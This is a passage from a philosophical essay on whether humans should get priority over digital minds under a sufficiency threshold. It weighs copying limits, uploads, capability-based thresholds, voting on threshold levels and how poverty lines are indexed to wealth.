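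The principles also permit some differences in treatment. Two beings with the same status may have different interests at stake. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of treating a younger patient before an older one because the younger one will benefit more. The principles also settle little about an AI system that is unlike any human, since they apply only to comparisons between beings that work in the same way. Mathers points out in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the substrate principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

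The racial analogy holds only in part. Racial doctrines relied on invented or irrelevant differences, whereas digital minds differ from us in ways that plainly matter for sharing resources, such as how easily anyone can copy them. Shulman and Bostrom agree that treating very different minds differently needn't be objectionable. But they say this doesn't justify treating a close emulation of a human brain worse than a human, or favouring humans over minds whose needs carry more moral weight. So the analogy does apply to a guarantee that excludes minds merely for being made of silicon, and a defence of the guarantee needs another reason for excluding them.

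### Ties, property and compromise

Whatever the ground for the guarantee is, it has to cover every human and exclude digital minds. It also has to stop applying at the threshold, because premise 3 gives humans no advantage beyond that point.

One possible reason to limit the guarantee to humans is that we have special ties to each other. Parents may put their own children first without believing that other children matter less, and governments spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom consider extending this idea to whole communities or species. But they object that digital minds could belong to our communities too, as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and that we might have closer ties to them than to human strangers far away.

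Ties extend to some digital minds but give little reason to favour distant humans, whom the two-stage rule covers in full. They also still matter above the threshold, since parents go on favouring children who have plenty. And ties give different people different reasons. If being human gives me a reason to favour humans, being digital presumably gives a digital official a reason to favour digital minds, but a government that serves both needs a reason it can give to both.

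Property rights are another possible reason for the guarantee to cover only humans. Humans own nearly everything today, and many moral theories forbid taking it from them. But property rights protect people in proportion to what they own, so they guarantee nothing to someone who owns nothing, and funding a guarantee for that person may mean taxing other owners. Property rights also don't lapse once the owner has enough, so if they justified the guarantee, they would also be an objection to weighing human and digital interests equally afterward.

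Shulman and Bostrom mention a contractarian version, in which humans are entitled to a large share because they are powerful. They warn that weighing claims by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to might makes right. This approach would also stop protecting humans once they lost that power, when they would need protection most.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves defend giving humans a small share as a compromise, and that argument fits the rule better. They think it plausible that someone uncertain about population ethics should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if that person suspects that creating super-beneficiaries would be a better use of them. They compare privileges for humans with the protection that societies already give to minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. This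 compromise has a reason to stop at the threshold, because in a rich enough world humans at that point have most of what matters to them, and the remaining resources would benefit others more.

A bargain doesn't support giving the guarantee absolute priority. People with nearly any view can accept a guarantee that takes a ten-thousandth of all resources, but a person who gives even moderate weight to digital interests has good reason to refuse one that takes 60%. The consent of digital minds is also in question, because developers could engineer them to endorse the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would be acceptable, given how people would react to a plan to engineer human children in the same way.

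### Minds that anyone can copy

Premise 4 also has a practical side. Even if digital minds have a claim to enough, copying might create too many of them to satisfy every claim.

Existing numbers of digital minds wouldn't make a universal guarantee difficult. If the 120-to-one ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy case also holds for the cost of a good enough life, a billion digital minds would cost as much as about 8.3 million people, or a thousandth of humanity. It would take 960 billion digital minds to cost as much as eight billion humans. Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be so cheap. If digital minds turn out to be expensive, a universal guarantee will be harder to afford, but there will also be less reason to fear that they will outbid humans.

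Mathers objects more directly to the claim that humans could keep a liveable basic income only through favouritism or limits on copying digital minds. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that other citizens can't claim, because disabled people have greater needs, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. If a human needs more than a digital mind to reach the same standard of living, a government could likewise pay the human more without treating humanity as special.

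This works if the aim is to bring everyone to the same level of welfare, but not if the aim is to get the most benefit from each unit of resources. In the worked example, the equal-welfare allocation gives each human 50 units and each digital mind 5, without privileging humans.

Growth in the number of digital minds is still a problem even when payments are based on need. In the earlier basic-income example, equal payments stop covering the humans' needs within a month, while payments based on need keep everyone alive for six months. In the seventh month there are 6,400 digital minds, and the payments total 1,240 units, more than the fund's 1,200.

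So unlimited copying would eventually make any universal guarantee impossible to keep, but that doesn't show that digital minds have no claim. If a lifeboat can't hold everyone, it doesn't follow that only the passengers from one country have a claim to a seat. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably restrict such reactors, but I doubt that many people would say the babies had no right to food.

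### One threshold for everyone, with limits on copying

The reactor case suggests covering every mind and controlling how many there are. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproductive permits and bonds that prospective parents would post to cover their offspring's needs. Bostrom and Shulman add that once digital minds exist, a universal safety net would require such rules in the short run, not only in the very long run.

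In the worked example, a rule could require anyone who creates a digital mind to deposit the two units that mind needs to reach 20. The 1,000 units would then support 400 digital minds alongside the ten humans. Every mind would have enough, so a guarantee only for humans would add nothing.

Limiting the guarantee to humans makes a difference when something goes wrong. Suppose a disaster cuts the 1,000 units to 500. A universal rule that minimises the total shortfall again leaves the humans with nothing. A universal rule that always helps the worst off first leaves everyone at 10. The two-stage rule keeps the humans at 20 and leaves 7.5 for each digital mind if they share equally. I find it hard to choose between the last two, because 10 for everyone seems a fair way to share a disaster. But if the limits on copying also fail and there are 10,000 digital minds, helping the worst off first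 leaves everyone below 0.5. Human priority is most valuable as insurance against such failures.

Enforcing limits on copying could also intrude on people's privacy. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of everything else. Without something like this inspector, a universal guarantee would require a great deal of surveillance.

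### A threshold for each kind of mind

A single threshold suits mice badly because it is too high for a mouse's life. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead favors a threshold for each species, as she told McCordick in *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, an interview for The New Republic. For humans, she lists ten central capabilities, such as health, bodily integrity and play, and holds that a just society brings everyone to a minimum level of each. Animals would have their own lists, since an elephant needs a matriarchal herd, for example, and a dolphin needs a large pod. An animal receives minimal justice when it is above a reasonable threshold for its kind. Kyllönen, in *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, likewise proposes that each organism's threshold should depend on what flourishing means for its species.

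Nussbaum relies on scientists who have spent years living with baboons or elephants to find out what those animals need. Digital minds may have no stable nature to discover, because a designer chooses what they need. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds that want only for a particular red button to be pressed at least once. A company that wanted to owe its digital workers nothing could build workers that are easily satisfied. Someone who wanted a larger share of public money could build minds that flourish only with enormous amounts of computing power.

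Separate thresholds wouldn't protect humans from being outnumbered either. If the digital threshold were lowered from 20 to 5 in the case with 1,000 units and 10,000 digital minds, bringing all the digital minds to 5 would take 5,000 units, so minimising the total shortfall would still give the humans nothing. Measuring each shortfall as a fraction of the threshold for that kind is even worse for the humans. One unit then brings two digital minds from zero to their threshold but takes a human only a twentieth of the way, so the digital advantage grows from tenfold to fortyfold.

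Nussbaum's idea is still useful for working out what a given digital mind needs. It doesn't decide who goes first.

### A floor against suffering

A more modest change keeps the human threshold and adds a lower one for all minds. Kyllönen, citing the philosopher Robert Huseby, mentions a version of sufficientarianism with a second threshold at the point where a life becomes miserable. On this view, misery is worse than any amount of merely not having enough. Adding this to the two-stage rule would mean relieving misery in all minds first, then bringing humans to the higher threshold, then sharing the surplus.

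Bostrom and Shulman want to put great weight on reducing suffering, especially when it is severe. They also point out that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly bad lives, so humans would lose little from a ban on creating them, and any compromise should include one.

Suppose the 100 digital minds in the worked example start at −5 instead of zero, and that anything below zero is misery. Bringing them to zero takes half a unit each, or 50 units in total. With 1,000 units available, the humans still reach 20 and only the surplus shrinks. With 150 units, the humans get 10 points each instead of 15. I think that loss is worth accepting to avoid a rule under which no amount of digital agony could ever outweigh a slight human shortfall.

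The floor has the same weakness as a universal threshold. If someone creates 10,000 minds at −5, relieving them takes 5,000 units. But helping a miserable program may take much less than helping a miserable person, because an operator could pause it and store its state until there are resources to run it well. Whether pausing wrongs the mind would depend partly on what it wants. The floor would also need a ban on creating minds that can't have decent lives, which Bostrom and Shulman already favour.

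### Uploads, enhanced humans and emulations

If the guarantee covers humans, somebody has to decide who is human. I think the reasons above settle most of the hard cases.

The guarantee should still cover a person who moves from a brain to a computer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a human brain emulation can be conscious and can count as survival, much like waking from a coma. If they are right, an uploaded person already had the guarantee, and uploading is no reason to cancel it. It would be perverse for a poor patient to lose the right to a decent life by choosing the one treatment that could save them. If digital living is cheap, supporting uploaded people will also cost less than it did before.

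It is harder to decide whether the guarantee should cover each copy of an upload. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. They suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. Copies could share a vote, but if a thousand of them shared one guarantee, each would get only a thousandth of what it needs. It would be better to require people to provide for their copies before making them.

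Heavily enhanced humans should stay covered, because enhancement can happen one implant at a time, with no obvious point at which a person's claim would end. Most enhanced people will probably be above the threshold anyway. The exception is someone who now needs a data centre to think at their usual speed. The guarantee should give that person a life that is good enough by ordinary human standards, not enhanced ones, or people could enlarge their claims at will. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a mind could destroy personal identity. If the original person hasn't survived, the result is a new mind that nobody gave birth to, so the guarantee may not cover it.

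The remaining case is a digital mind that exactly emulates a human one but never had a human body. By the principles of substrate and ontogeny non-discrimination, it has the same moral status as a human with the same functionality and experience. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, accept the substrate principle but possibly not the ontogeny principle, because they think we have special duties to beings we create. Such duties would strengthen the emulation's claim to the guarantee. The only reason left to exclude it is that there might be too many others like it, and limiting copying is a better way to address that.

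An exact emulation should therefore count as human for stage one, and its creator should pay for its support. Bostrom and Shulman would allow restrictions on the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive for making them. Restricting votes does that, but withholding the means of a decent life would punish the emulation for its creator's offence. If there were ever too many illegal copies to support with the money available, storing some without running them would be less bad than running them all in poverty.

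On this reading, "human" means anyone with a human mind, whether born or built. Other digital minds would have the floor against suffering and an equal claim on the surplus, but not the guarantee. The boundary is blurry, since an engineer could take an exact emulation of a human mind and alter one trait at a time until nothing human was left. A law would still have to draw a line, and minds just beyond it would have a reasonable complaint.

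## What counts as a good enough life

The worked example set the threshold at 20 points but didn't describe a life at that level. Anyone using the two-stage rule has to describe one, and Basili and colleagues divide that task into two questions: what humans need enough of, and how much of it is enough. The answers determine which humans have priority and how much is left for digital minds afterwards.

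### Enough of what

Political philosophers use "currency" for what should be distributed under a theory of justice. One candidate is resources, such as income. Others are felt well-being (how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experiences are) and preference satisfaction (how far people get what they want). Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the idea of capabilities, which are what a person is able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but still has the capability to be well nourished because they could choose to eat.

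Two invented people, Ana and Ben, each have $30,000 worth of goods and services a year, which is plenty in this example. Ana lives in a comfortable institution that she can't leave. She enjoys her days and wants nothing different. Ben lives where he likes, chose his job and takes part in politics, but he has been miserable for years and wants more than anything to feel better.

| Currency | Ana, content but confined | Ben, free but miserable |
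|---|---|---|
| Resources | Enough | Enough |
| Felt well-being | Enough | Not enough |
| Satisfied preferences | Enough | Not enough |
| Capabilities | Not enough | Enough, unless the list includes mental health |

Resources are the easiest to measure, but people need different amounts of them. In the earlier example, a disabled human gains half a point per unit, so giving everyone 20 units would leave that person at 10 points. Bringing all ten humans to 20 points would take 220 units instead of 200.

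A threshold for felt well-being or satisfied preferences corrects for that, but people get used to deprivation. *Why Equality Matters*, a review in The New Rambler of Frankfurt's book on inequality, questions why contentment should be the goal of distributive justice if hardship can teach people to be content with little. The two-stage rule makes this problem worse. If several policies would bring every human to the threshold, stage two, under the greatest-sum standard, tends to select the one that uses the fewest resources, because digital minds gain so much from whatever is left over. So if a drug could make Ana's life feel good enough with fewer resources than it would take to give her a home and a job, the rule would favour the drug.

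A capability threshold prevents this, because a contented person on the drug still can't do much. It is also easier to check. Basili and colleagues note that officials can observe capabilities but must rely on people to report their own welfare, and that people would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their misery if low welfare gave them absolute priority.

Using capabilities in stage one means the rule no longer satisfies the strong Pareto principle, at least if stage two still measures welfare. Suppose that releasing Ana would make her less happy and benefit nobody else. The rule would count her release as an improvement because her capability shortfall would shrink, even though she would lose welfare and nobody would gain any. Some people will see that as a reason to reject capabilities, while others will think that Ana should be free to leave whether or not she would enjoy it. A capability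 list that includes mental health at least captures what is wrong in both lives, which makes it the most promising measure for stage one. Stage two still needs a different measure, because a list of human capabilities would fit most digital minds badly.

### How much is enough

Frankfurt's own standard concerned money. As Timmer quotes it, people have enough when they are content with no more money than they have, or when it is reasonable for them to be. Frankfurt explains that an unhappy person can have enough if more money wouldn't make them significantly less unhappy (quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *'On Inequality' argues that instead of the same, we should all have enough*). Ben could therefore meet this standard despite his misery. Robert Huseby also defines enough by contentment, but in terms of welfare rather than money, so Ben would fall short of his standard.

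Defining "enough" as contentment doesn't set any particular level. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* interprets Frankfurt's standard as one that can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. A public guarantee based on this standard would give more to people whose aims require more resources, leaving less for others, including digital minds.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for the badly off. For Crisp, people have enough when the spectator no longer feels compassion for them, though the spectator still wishes them well. He thinks having enough takes more than having one's needs met, because in a society of very rich people and a few very poor people whose needs are all met, the spectator would still favour some transfers to the poor.

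Crisp's intuition is that eighty very good years on Earth would be enough for any being, and quite possibly more than enough. A digital mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would have eighty years of experience in about 29 days, and if its life had been good, Crisp's spectator would feel no compassion for it after that.

Crisp also wonders whether the spectator would set the threshold much higher after learning that the universe contained trillions of beings far better off than any human, and finds the question hard to answer. Super-beneficiaries could make it a practical question. If their existence raised the threshold, every human might fall below it. The two-stage rule would then take resources from the super-beneficiaries and give them to humans, because the super-beneficiaries' lives were so good.

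Axelsen and Nielsen suggest a standard that depends less on anyone's feelings. They want everyone to have freedom from duress, defined as "freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life". Ana is under duress on most readings, since she can't leave. In a later paper, Nielsen and Axelsen sort the central capabilities into three groups, which cover physical needs and people's interests as agents and as social beings. Basili and colleagues describe Nicole Hassoun's account of the minimally good life as offering general criteria for adapting the threshold to the population it covers. Both standards seem to require more than survival but much less than luxury.

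Bostrom and Shulman's "fantastically good life" is a much higher standard than any of these. It includes the option of becoming posthuman, and the resources this would take have no obvious limit, because an enhanced mind could keep using more computing power.

### What the level costs digital minds

The accounts don't include prices, so the table below uses three invented ones. As before, it assumes eight billion people and world output of $100 trillion a year, all of it available for sharing.

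| Annual cost of a good enough life | Share of today's output | Share of an economy 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (basic needs) | 40% | 0.04% |
| $30,000 (a comfortable life) | 240% | 0.24% |
| $10 million (a fantastically good life) | 80,000% | 80% |

Today's economy doesn't produce enough to give every human a comfortable life, so a rule that gave this absolute priority would leave digital minds with nothing. In the larger economy, guaranteeing comfort rather than only basic needs would take an extra 0.2% of output, and digital minds would have little reason to object. Guaranteeing every human a fantastically good life would still take four-fifths of output.

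Bostrom and Shulman's standard is a reasonable hope for a very rich future, but it is a poor threshold to give absolute priority. With that priority, even a slight human shortfall from a fantastic life would outweigh any gain to a digital mind that has almost nothing.

These prices are based on the assumption that a good enough life costs the same in both economies. Whether the threshold should rise with wealth is a separate question.

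### One threshold or several

A single threshold may hide what people lack, since someone can be rich but ill, or healthy but friendless. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (2021), Timmer distinguishes vertical thresholds from horizontal ones. Vertical thresholds mark different levels of the same good. For example, the floor against suffering that Kyllönen discusses is below the threshold for a good enough life. Horizontal thresholds apply to different goods, such as health and education.

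Nielsen (2025), in *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, combines the two in what he calls the umbel view. Nobody should have too little in any important sphere of life, and securing basic needs has absolute priority. Among the other spheres there is no fixed ranking, because Nielsen thinks their values have no common measure. A companion chapter, *Spheres, Capabilities, and Thresholds* (2025), uses capabilities as the currency and suggests eight spheres:

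- basic needs
- health
- education
- meaningful work
- political equality
- community
- social status
- reasonable autonomy

Nielsen offers the list as a contribution to public debate and would give particular priority to groups that fall short in several spheres at once.

The umbel view can't replace stage one without changes to the rest of the rule, because Nielsen is completely indifferent to inequality once nobody is below any threshold, whereas stage two still has to weigh everyone's interests. Humans could also fall short in some of the spheres because of what digital minds do, a problem that Nielsen's chapter summaries don't address.

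Suppose that a good enough life requires political equality, and that this includes having as much influence as digital voters. A small human minority could then be very rich and still fall short. Taking votes away from digital minds would help, and absolute priority would require this even if billions of digital minds lost their votes for a slight increase in human influence. Similarly, if digital workers do every job better than humans, the surest way to guarantee humans meaningful work may be to ban digital workers from some jobs. Nielsen avoids the worst of these problems by giving absolute priority only to basic needs. The two-stage rule could also limit its guarantee to things like food, health care and education, which humans can have without holding digital minds back.

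Stage one also needs a single figure for each person's shortfall. Basili and colleagues provide one by letting a society accept several combinations of goods as enough. Suppose it grades health and education from 0 to 3, and accepts either health 2 with education 1 or health 1 with education 2. Someone with 1 in both is one step short, and someone with health 0 and education 1 is two steps short. Adding up the steps gives a total shortfall. But this treats one step in health as equal to one step in education, which is the kind of comparison Nielsen thinks is impossible. A society could use finer grades for the goods it considers more important, but that amounts to choosing weights.

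### Whole lives or moments

A threshold must also specify the period it covers. Suppose a good enough life is eighty years at 20 points a year, or 1,600 in total. A woman who has lived sixty years at 30 points a year already has 1,800. If stage one uses only lifetime totals, she could spend her last twenty years in poverty and still meet the threshold.

Judging people moment by moment has the opposite fault. A millionaire with a bad headache is briefly below the threshold, so absolute priority would put giving them a painkiller ahead of every digital mind's interests.

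Crisp compares two cases. In the first, you have a spare cinema ticket that would raise its recipient's present welfare by one point. Poor's welfare is always 10, while Rich's is usually 100 but is 10 today because of a terrible headache. Compassion favours Poor. In the second, Rich is dying in pain over several days. Rich's life as a whole is at 100, but his present welfare is 5, and pain relief would raise it to 25. The same money would raise Poor's life as a whole from 30 to 31. Here compassion favours Rich. Crisp concludes that welfare over a whole life and welfare at a given time both matter, and that present suffering counts for a lot when we assess people at a particular time.

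Jecker, who writes about justice between age groups, objects to inequalities that push people below a minimum of central capabilities at some stage of life. This standard fits a guarantee better than lifetime totals do, because someone with a happy past can still lack what they need now. A workable version would check whether people have enough over each year, with a separate rule for severe suffering at any time. Most headaches wouldn't put anyone below the yearly minimum, and the rule for suffering would cover Crisp's dying patient.

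### Is every threshold arbitrary?

A critic can ask why any given threshold isn't slightly higher or lower. Richard Arneson, whom Crisp quotes, doesn't see how anyone could pick out a unique level, or even a broad band, at which a person has enough. In *Is Sufficientarianism Sufficient?*, Hiebert (2015) examines several attempts to set a threshold and concludes that no principled one is available. Hiebert still thinks thresholds are useful in practice because they give policymakers measurable targets.

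Timmer has several replies. One is that a blurry boundary can still separate real differences, as day differs from night although no instant divides them. Another is that some goals can be fully met. If the aim is for people to be well nourished, food beyond a certain point does not further that aim, which is a reason to place the threshold there. A third is that an exact figure is often unnecessary. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, many people were clearly below any reasonable threshold for basic needs.

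These replies work better for emergency relief than for the two-stage rule, where the exact level matters even when no human is in desperate need. In the worked example under the greatest-sum standard, raising T from 20 to 21 gives the humans ten more points in total and takes 100 from the digital minds. Timmer suggests that when it is unclear whether someone has enough, we could treat them as if they didn't. With absolute priority, that caution can take a lot away from whoever would otherwise receive the surplus.

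Timmer's most useful reply is to distinguish natural thresholds from political ones. A natural threshold is a fact researchers can discover, such as the income at which people feel content. A political threshold expresses what people can reasonably agree they owe each other. It may be partly arbitrary, like a voting age of 18, and still be legitimate if people chose it by a fair procedure and can challenge it later. A threshold between humans and digital minds would almost certainly have to be political, because nothing in human biology determines how much humans may take before digital minds get a share.

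### Does anything make a threshold matter?

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks why a threshold would matter at all, leaving aside where to put it. He challenges the view that an outcome is better if people below the threshold gain, even when people above it would otherwise gain just as much or more. He asks for whom that outcome is better.

The benefit to the recipient can't explain why sufficientarians favor people below the threshold. A spoonful of caviar might benefit a hungry homeless person and a wealthy connoisseur equally, and sufficientarians would still prefer to give it to the homeless person. A benefit to the giver can't explain it either, since sufficientarians are equally pleased if someone escapes poverty by finding gold. Benefits to third parties or society as a whole also fail to explain it, because sufficientarians would lift someone over the threshold even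 if everyone else lost by it and total welfare fell.

Segall adds a case about one person, Bob, whose guardian must choose between two treatments. The threshold for a good enough life is 20. One treatment leaves Bob at 21 for certain. The other gives him an even chance of 19 or 30, which averages 24.5. Bob's interests plausibly favour the gamble, but absolute priority for benefits below the threshold favours the safe treatment. Sufficientarians must therefore hold that an option can be better without being better for anyone.

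Segall doesn't think this alone refutes them, since egalitarians and prioritarians must say similar things. But egalitarians and prioritarians can point to an impersonal value, such as equality or the greater urgency of helping the worse off. Segall considers virtue, desert, autonomy, priority and fairness, and finds that none of them explains why a particular threshold should matter. Nor does Segall think Crisp's appeal to compassion settles the question. Crisp (2003), replying to the philosopher Larry Temkin, says that the spectator's feelings are meant to track the claims of justice, but Segall answers that we should then rely on justice directly.

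This test is somewhat unfair, because Segall allows prioritarians to treat the urgency of helping the worse off as a basic value but doesn't allow sufficientarians to treat having enough as one. Timmer does treat it as one, holding that the value of reaching the threshold can't be wholly derived from other values. Still, a sudden change at one point needs more explanation than a gradual one, and calling the change basic doesn't explain it.

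The objection applies to the two-stage rule if the rule ranks outcomes by how good they are. It doesn't apply to duties of justice, as Segall makes clear, or to thresholds that serve some other purpose. The strongest arguments for a human guarantee were that it is a fair compromise between moral views and an insurance against digital minds outbidding humans. If those are its purposes, its supporters don't have to believe that the world becomes better in some special way when a human goes from 19.9 to 20, but they still need a separate defence of absolute priority.

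### A range of acceptable thresholds

If nobody can justify an exact level, one option is to use a range of thresholds, as Cato (2024) does in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*. One outcome is then better than another only if it leaves fewer people below each threshold in the range.

In Cato's example, the first outcome leaves one person at 9 and another at 10,000, and the second leaves both at 11. With a threshold of 10, the second is better by a headcount of people below the threshold, although one person loses 9,989 points and the other gains only two. With a range from 10 to 50, neither outcome ranks above the other, because the second has fewer people below 10 but more below 50. If both people would end up at 51, redistribution is better at every threshold in the range, however much the rich person loses. Cato's range therefore keeps absolute priority for people who rise from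 below the range to above it, but not for small gains that cross a threshold.

"Undecided" doesn't mean "equally good". If the two outcomes were equally good, a slight improvement to either would make it the better one. But raising both people from 11 to 11.5 leaves the comparison undecided.

The two-stage rule could also use a range of thresholds. The simplest way is to apply the whole rule once for each threshold, and to count one outcome as better than another only if it is better every time. The worked example has ten humans, 100 digital minds and 1,000 units. If stage two uses the greatest sum and the range runs from 20 to 50, giving each human 20 points is better than giving each 10, and 50 is better than 60. The rule can't rank any two amounts from 20 to 50, because lower thresholds leave more for the digital minds and higher ones give more to the humans.

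So the range determines who gets 700 of the 1,000 units and leaves 300 in dispute. A range from 20 to 25 would leave only 50 in dispute. Cato proves that, for headcounts, widening the range leaves more comparisons undecided.

It is tempting to let stage two settle whatever stage one leaves open, but this can go in a circle. Suppose there are two humans and three possible outcomes, and the range is still 20 to 50:

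- In A, the humans are at 19.5 and 50, and total welfare, including that of digital minds, is 100.
- In B, the humans are at 19 and 50, and total welfare is 300.
- In C, both humans are at 30, and total welfare is 200.

A has a smaller human shortfall than B at every threshold, so A is better than B. C has a smaller shortfall than A and B at a threshold of 20 but a larger one at 50, so stage two would compare C with each of them by total welfare, making B better than C and C better than A. Whichever outcome a government chose, another would be better. Applying the whole rule at each threshold avoids such cycles, but someone still has to choose a threshold within the range.

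### Choosing the threshold by vote

Democratic choice is an obvious way to do this, and Basili and colleagues ask whether people could manipulate it. They look for strategy-proof voting rules, under which no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion.

Suppose five voters think the threshold should be 15, 20, 22, 40 and 90. The average is 37.4, but the voter who wants 90 could raise it to 119.4 by claiming to want 500. Majority rule would select the median, 22, because a majority would reject any higher or lower threshold. The false claim wouldn't change the median, so voters gain nothing by exaggerating.

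Basili and colleagues proved in July 2026 that this also works for thresholds that cover several capabilities at once. When the number of voters is odd, simple majority voting is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and respects unanimous opinions. If the number is even, the voters could choose a president who gets two votes.

The result assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite threshold and never prefers an option further from it to a nearer one on the same side. This is plausible if people are judging how much is enough, but it can fail. A voter might want a guarantee of 50, generous enough for people to refuse bad jobs, but prefer no guarantee to a mediocre one of 20 that lets employers pay less. If the other two voters want 0 and 20, an honest vote for 50 produces 20, which this voter likes least. The voter does better by dishonestly voting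 for 0, which produces 0.

A larger problem is who gets to vote. Basili and colleagues let the people concerned, their representatives or appointed experts decide, and don't discuss digital minds. If the ten humans in the earlier example vote alongside 101 digital minds (so that the total is odd), and everyone votes for their own interests, the digital minds will vote for a threshold of zero and easily win. Strategy-proof voting doesn't help the humans here, because the digital minds can win by voting honestly.

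If only humans voted, self-interested voters would instead set the threshold high enough to absorb all 1,000 units, since each of them benefits from a higher threshold. Digital minds have a strong case for a say, because any resources the guarantee uses come out of their share. But giving each of them one vote brings back the problem of copying.

A council with equal numbers of human and digital delegates would prevent either side from winning by outnumbering the other. Suppose it had ten delegates from each side and one neutral member. If all the humans wanted more than the neutral member did and all the digital delegates wanted less, the neutral member's vote would be the median. That would give one member great power, and both sides would fight over the appointment. Limiting the council to a range agreed in advance would lower the stakes. People could agree on that range before digital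 minds become numerous, while humans still have the power to insist on a decent minimum and don't yet know how rich the world will be.

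## Moving the threshold as wealth and expectations rise

People who agree on a threshold today can't know what things will cost in fifty years, how rich the world will be or what medicine will be able to do. So they also need an index, a rule for changing the threshold as those things change. The choice of index may hardly matter over a decade, but if digital minds make the economy a thousand times larger, that choice can matter more than the initial threshold.

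There are four main ways to index a threshold:

- Fix a bundle of goods, such as a certain amount of food, housing and medical care, and pay whatever it costs.
- Fix a level of welfare or capability, and pay whatever it takes to reach that level under current conditions.
- Fix a share of average or median income.
- Combine a fixed amount with a share of income.

A fixed bundle is easiest to check, but it goes out of date. A list of necessities from 1950 would leave out internet access, and someone who can't get online now has trouble applying for jobs or using a bank. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in Smith's time a European labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt.

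*Weakly Relative Poverty* (Ravallion and Chen, 2011) cites Smith's shirt and traces the general principle to Amartya Sen, who argued in 1983 that poverty can be absolute in terms of capabilities and relative in terms of goods. Being able to appear in public without shame is the same capability everywhere, but it takes more goods in a rich society than in a poor one. Gough's *Sufficiency as a Value Standard* (2023) similarly distinguishes universal needs, such as shelter, from "need satisfiers", the goods and services that meet those needs in a particular place and time, such as a certain kind of house.

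The second method therefore keeps the capability fixed and revises the list of goods needed to achieve it. The cost of those goods can differ a lot even between neighbouring countries. The India Forum (2025) describes European Commission research that found that the poverty lines needed for comparable living standards vary considerably across the European Union, even after adjusting for price levels.

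Both methods need the right price index, and an economy full of digital minds makes it easy to choose the wrong one. In a hypothetical economy, human goods make up 10% of spending and computing makes up 90%. The price of computing then halves while the price of human goods doubles, perhaps because data centres compete for land and electricity. The general price level falls by 35%. A $10,000 guarantee linked to the general price level would drop to $6,500, although the goods it was meant to buy would now cost $20,000. To avoid this, officials would have to track the prices of what humans buy.

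### What happened to poverty lines

Poverty lines are thresholds that governments and the World Bank have been updating for decades. The best known is the World Bank's international poverty line, which is supposed to stay fixed in real terms. In 1990, researchers found that the national lines of six very poor countries were worth about $1 per person per day in 1985 prices. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the current figure at $3.00 in 2021 prices. Statisticians converted the national lines of 23 low-income countries into dollars of equal purchasing power and used the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04.

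The previous line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. New price data alone would have raised it to about $2.50, and the other 50 cents came mostly from poor countries revising their own lines. Many had improved their household surveys, for example by counting more of the food eaten outside the home. The World Bank says the increase reflects better measurement of basic needs rather than rising ambitions, but that the higher lines for middle-income countries, now $4.20 and $8.30, may partly reflect rising standards.

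So even a line that officials try to hold still can jump by 40% in one revision. Under the two-stage rule, each such revision would give humans absolute priority over digital minds for more resources because of an improved questionnaire.

The World Bank measures living standards against several daily dollar lines, none of which marks a good enough life. Its *Poverty, Prosperity and Planet Report 2026* (2026) counts 811 million people below $3.00 a day and 3.7 billion below $8.30, and describes most of the larger group as one shock away from falling back into poverty. The Bank's *Poverty* page also tracks how far people fall short of a "prosperity standard" of $28 a day.

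Rich countries mostly use the third method. In the United Kingdom, according to Trust for London's *How is poverty measured?*, people are in relative poverty if their income is below 60% of the current median. The country also publishes an absolute measure, 60% of the 2010/11 median, adjusted for inflation, so analysts can see whether poor people are getting richer or only keeping up.

If a poverty line is set at a constant share of income and everyone's income doubles, the line doubles too and the poverty rate stays the same. Ravallion and Chen describe several awkward results of measuring poverty this way. Relative poverty rose in Ireland while poor people's living standards improved, and it fell in New Zealand while their living standards got worse. The OECD once reported the same poverty rate for the United States and Mexico.

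To avoid this, Ravallion and Chen propose the weak relativity axiom: if all incomes rise by the same proportion, measured poverty must fall. An earlier proposal by Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon had set the line at the larger of a fixed survival minimum and about 37% of average consumption. It breaks the axiom in any country rich enough for the percentage to apply. Ravallion and Chen add a constant, so that the line is

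Z = max(Z*, a + kM),

where Z* is the survival minimum, M is average consumption, and a and k are positive numbers estimated from national poverty lines. The constant reflects their view that taking part in society costs something even in a very poor place.

The World Bank uses a formula of the same type for its societal poverty line, with the median in place of the average. In 2017 prices, the line is the larger of $2.15 a day and $1.15 plus half the national median. If the median is $20, the line is $11.15, and a person with $11 is poor. If all incomes double, the line rises to $21.15, but that person now has $22 and is no longer poor.

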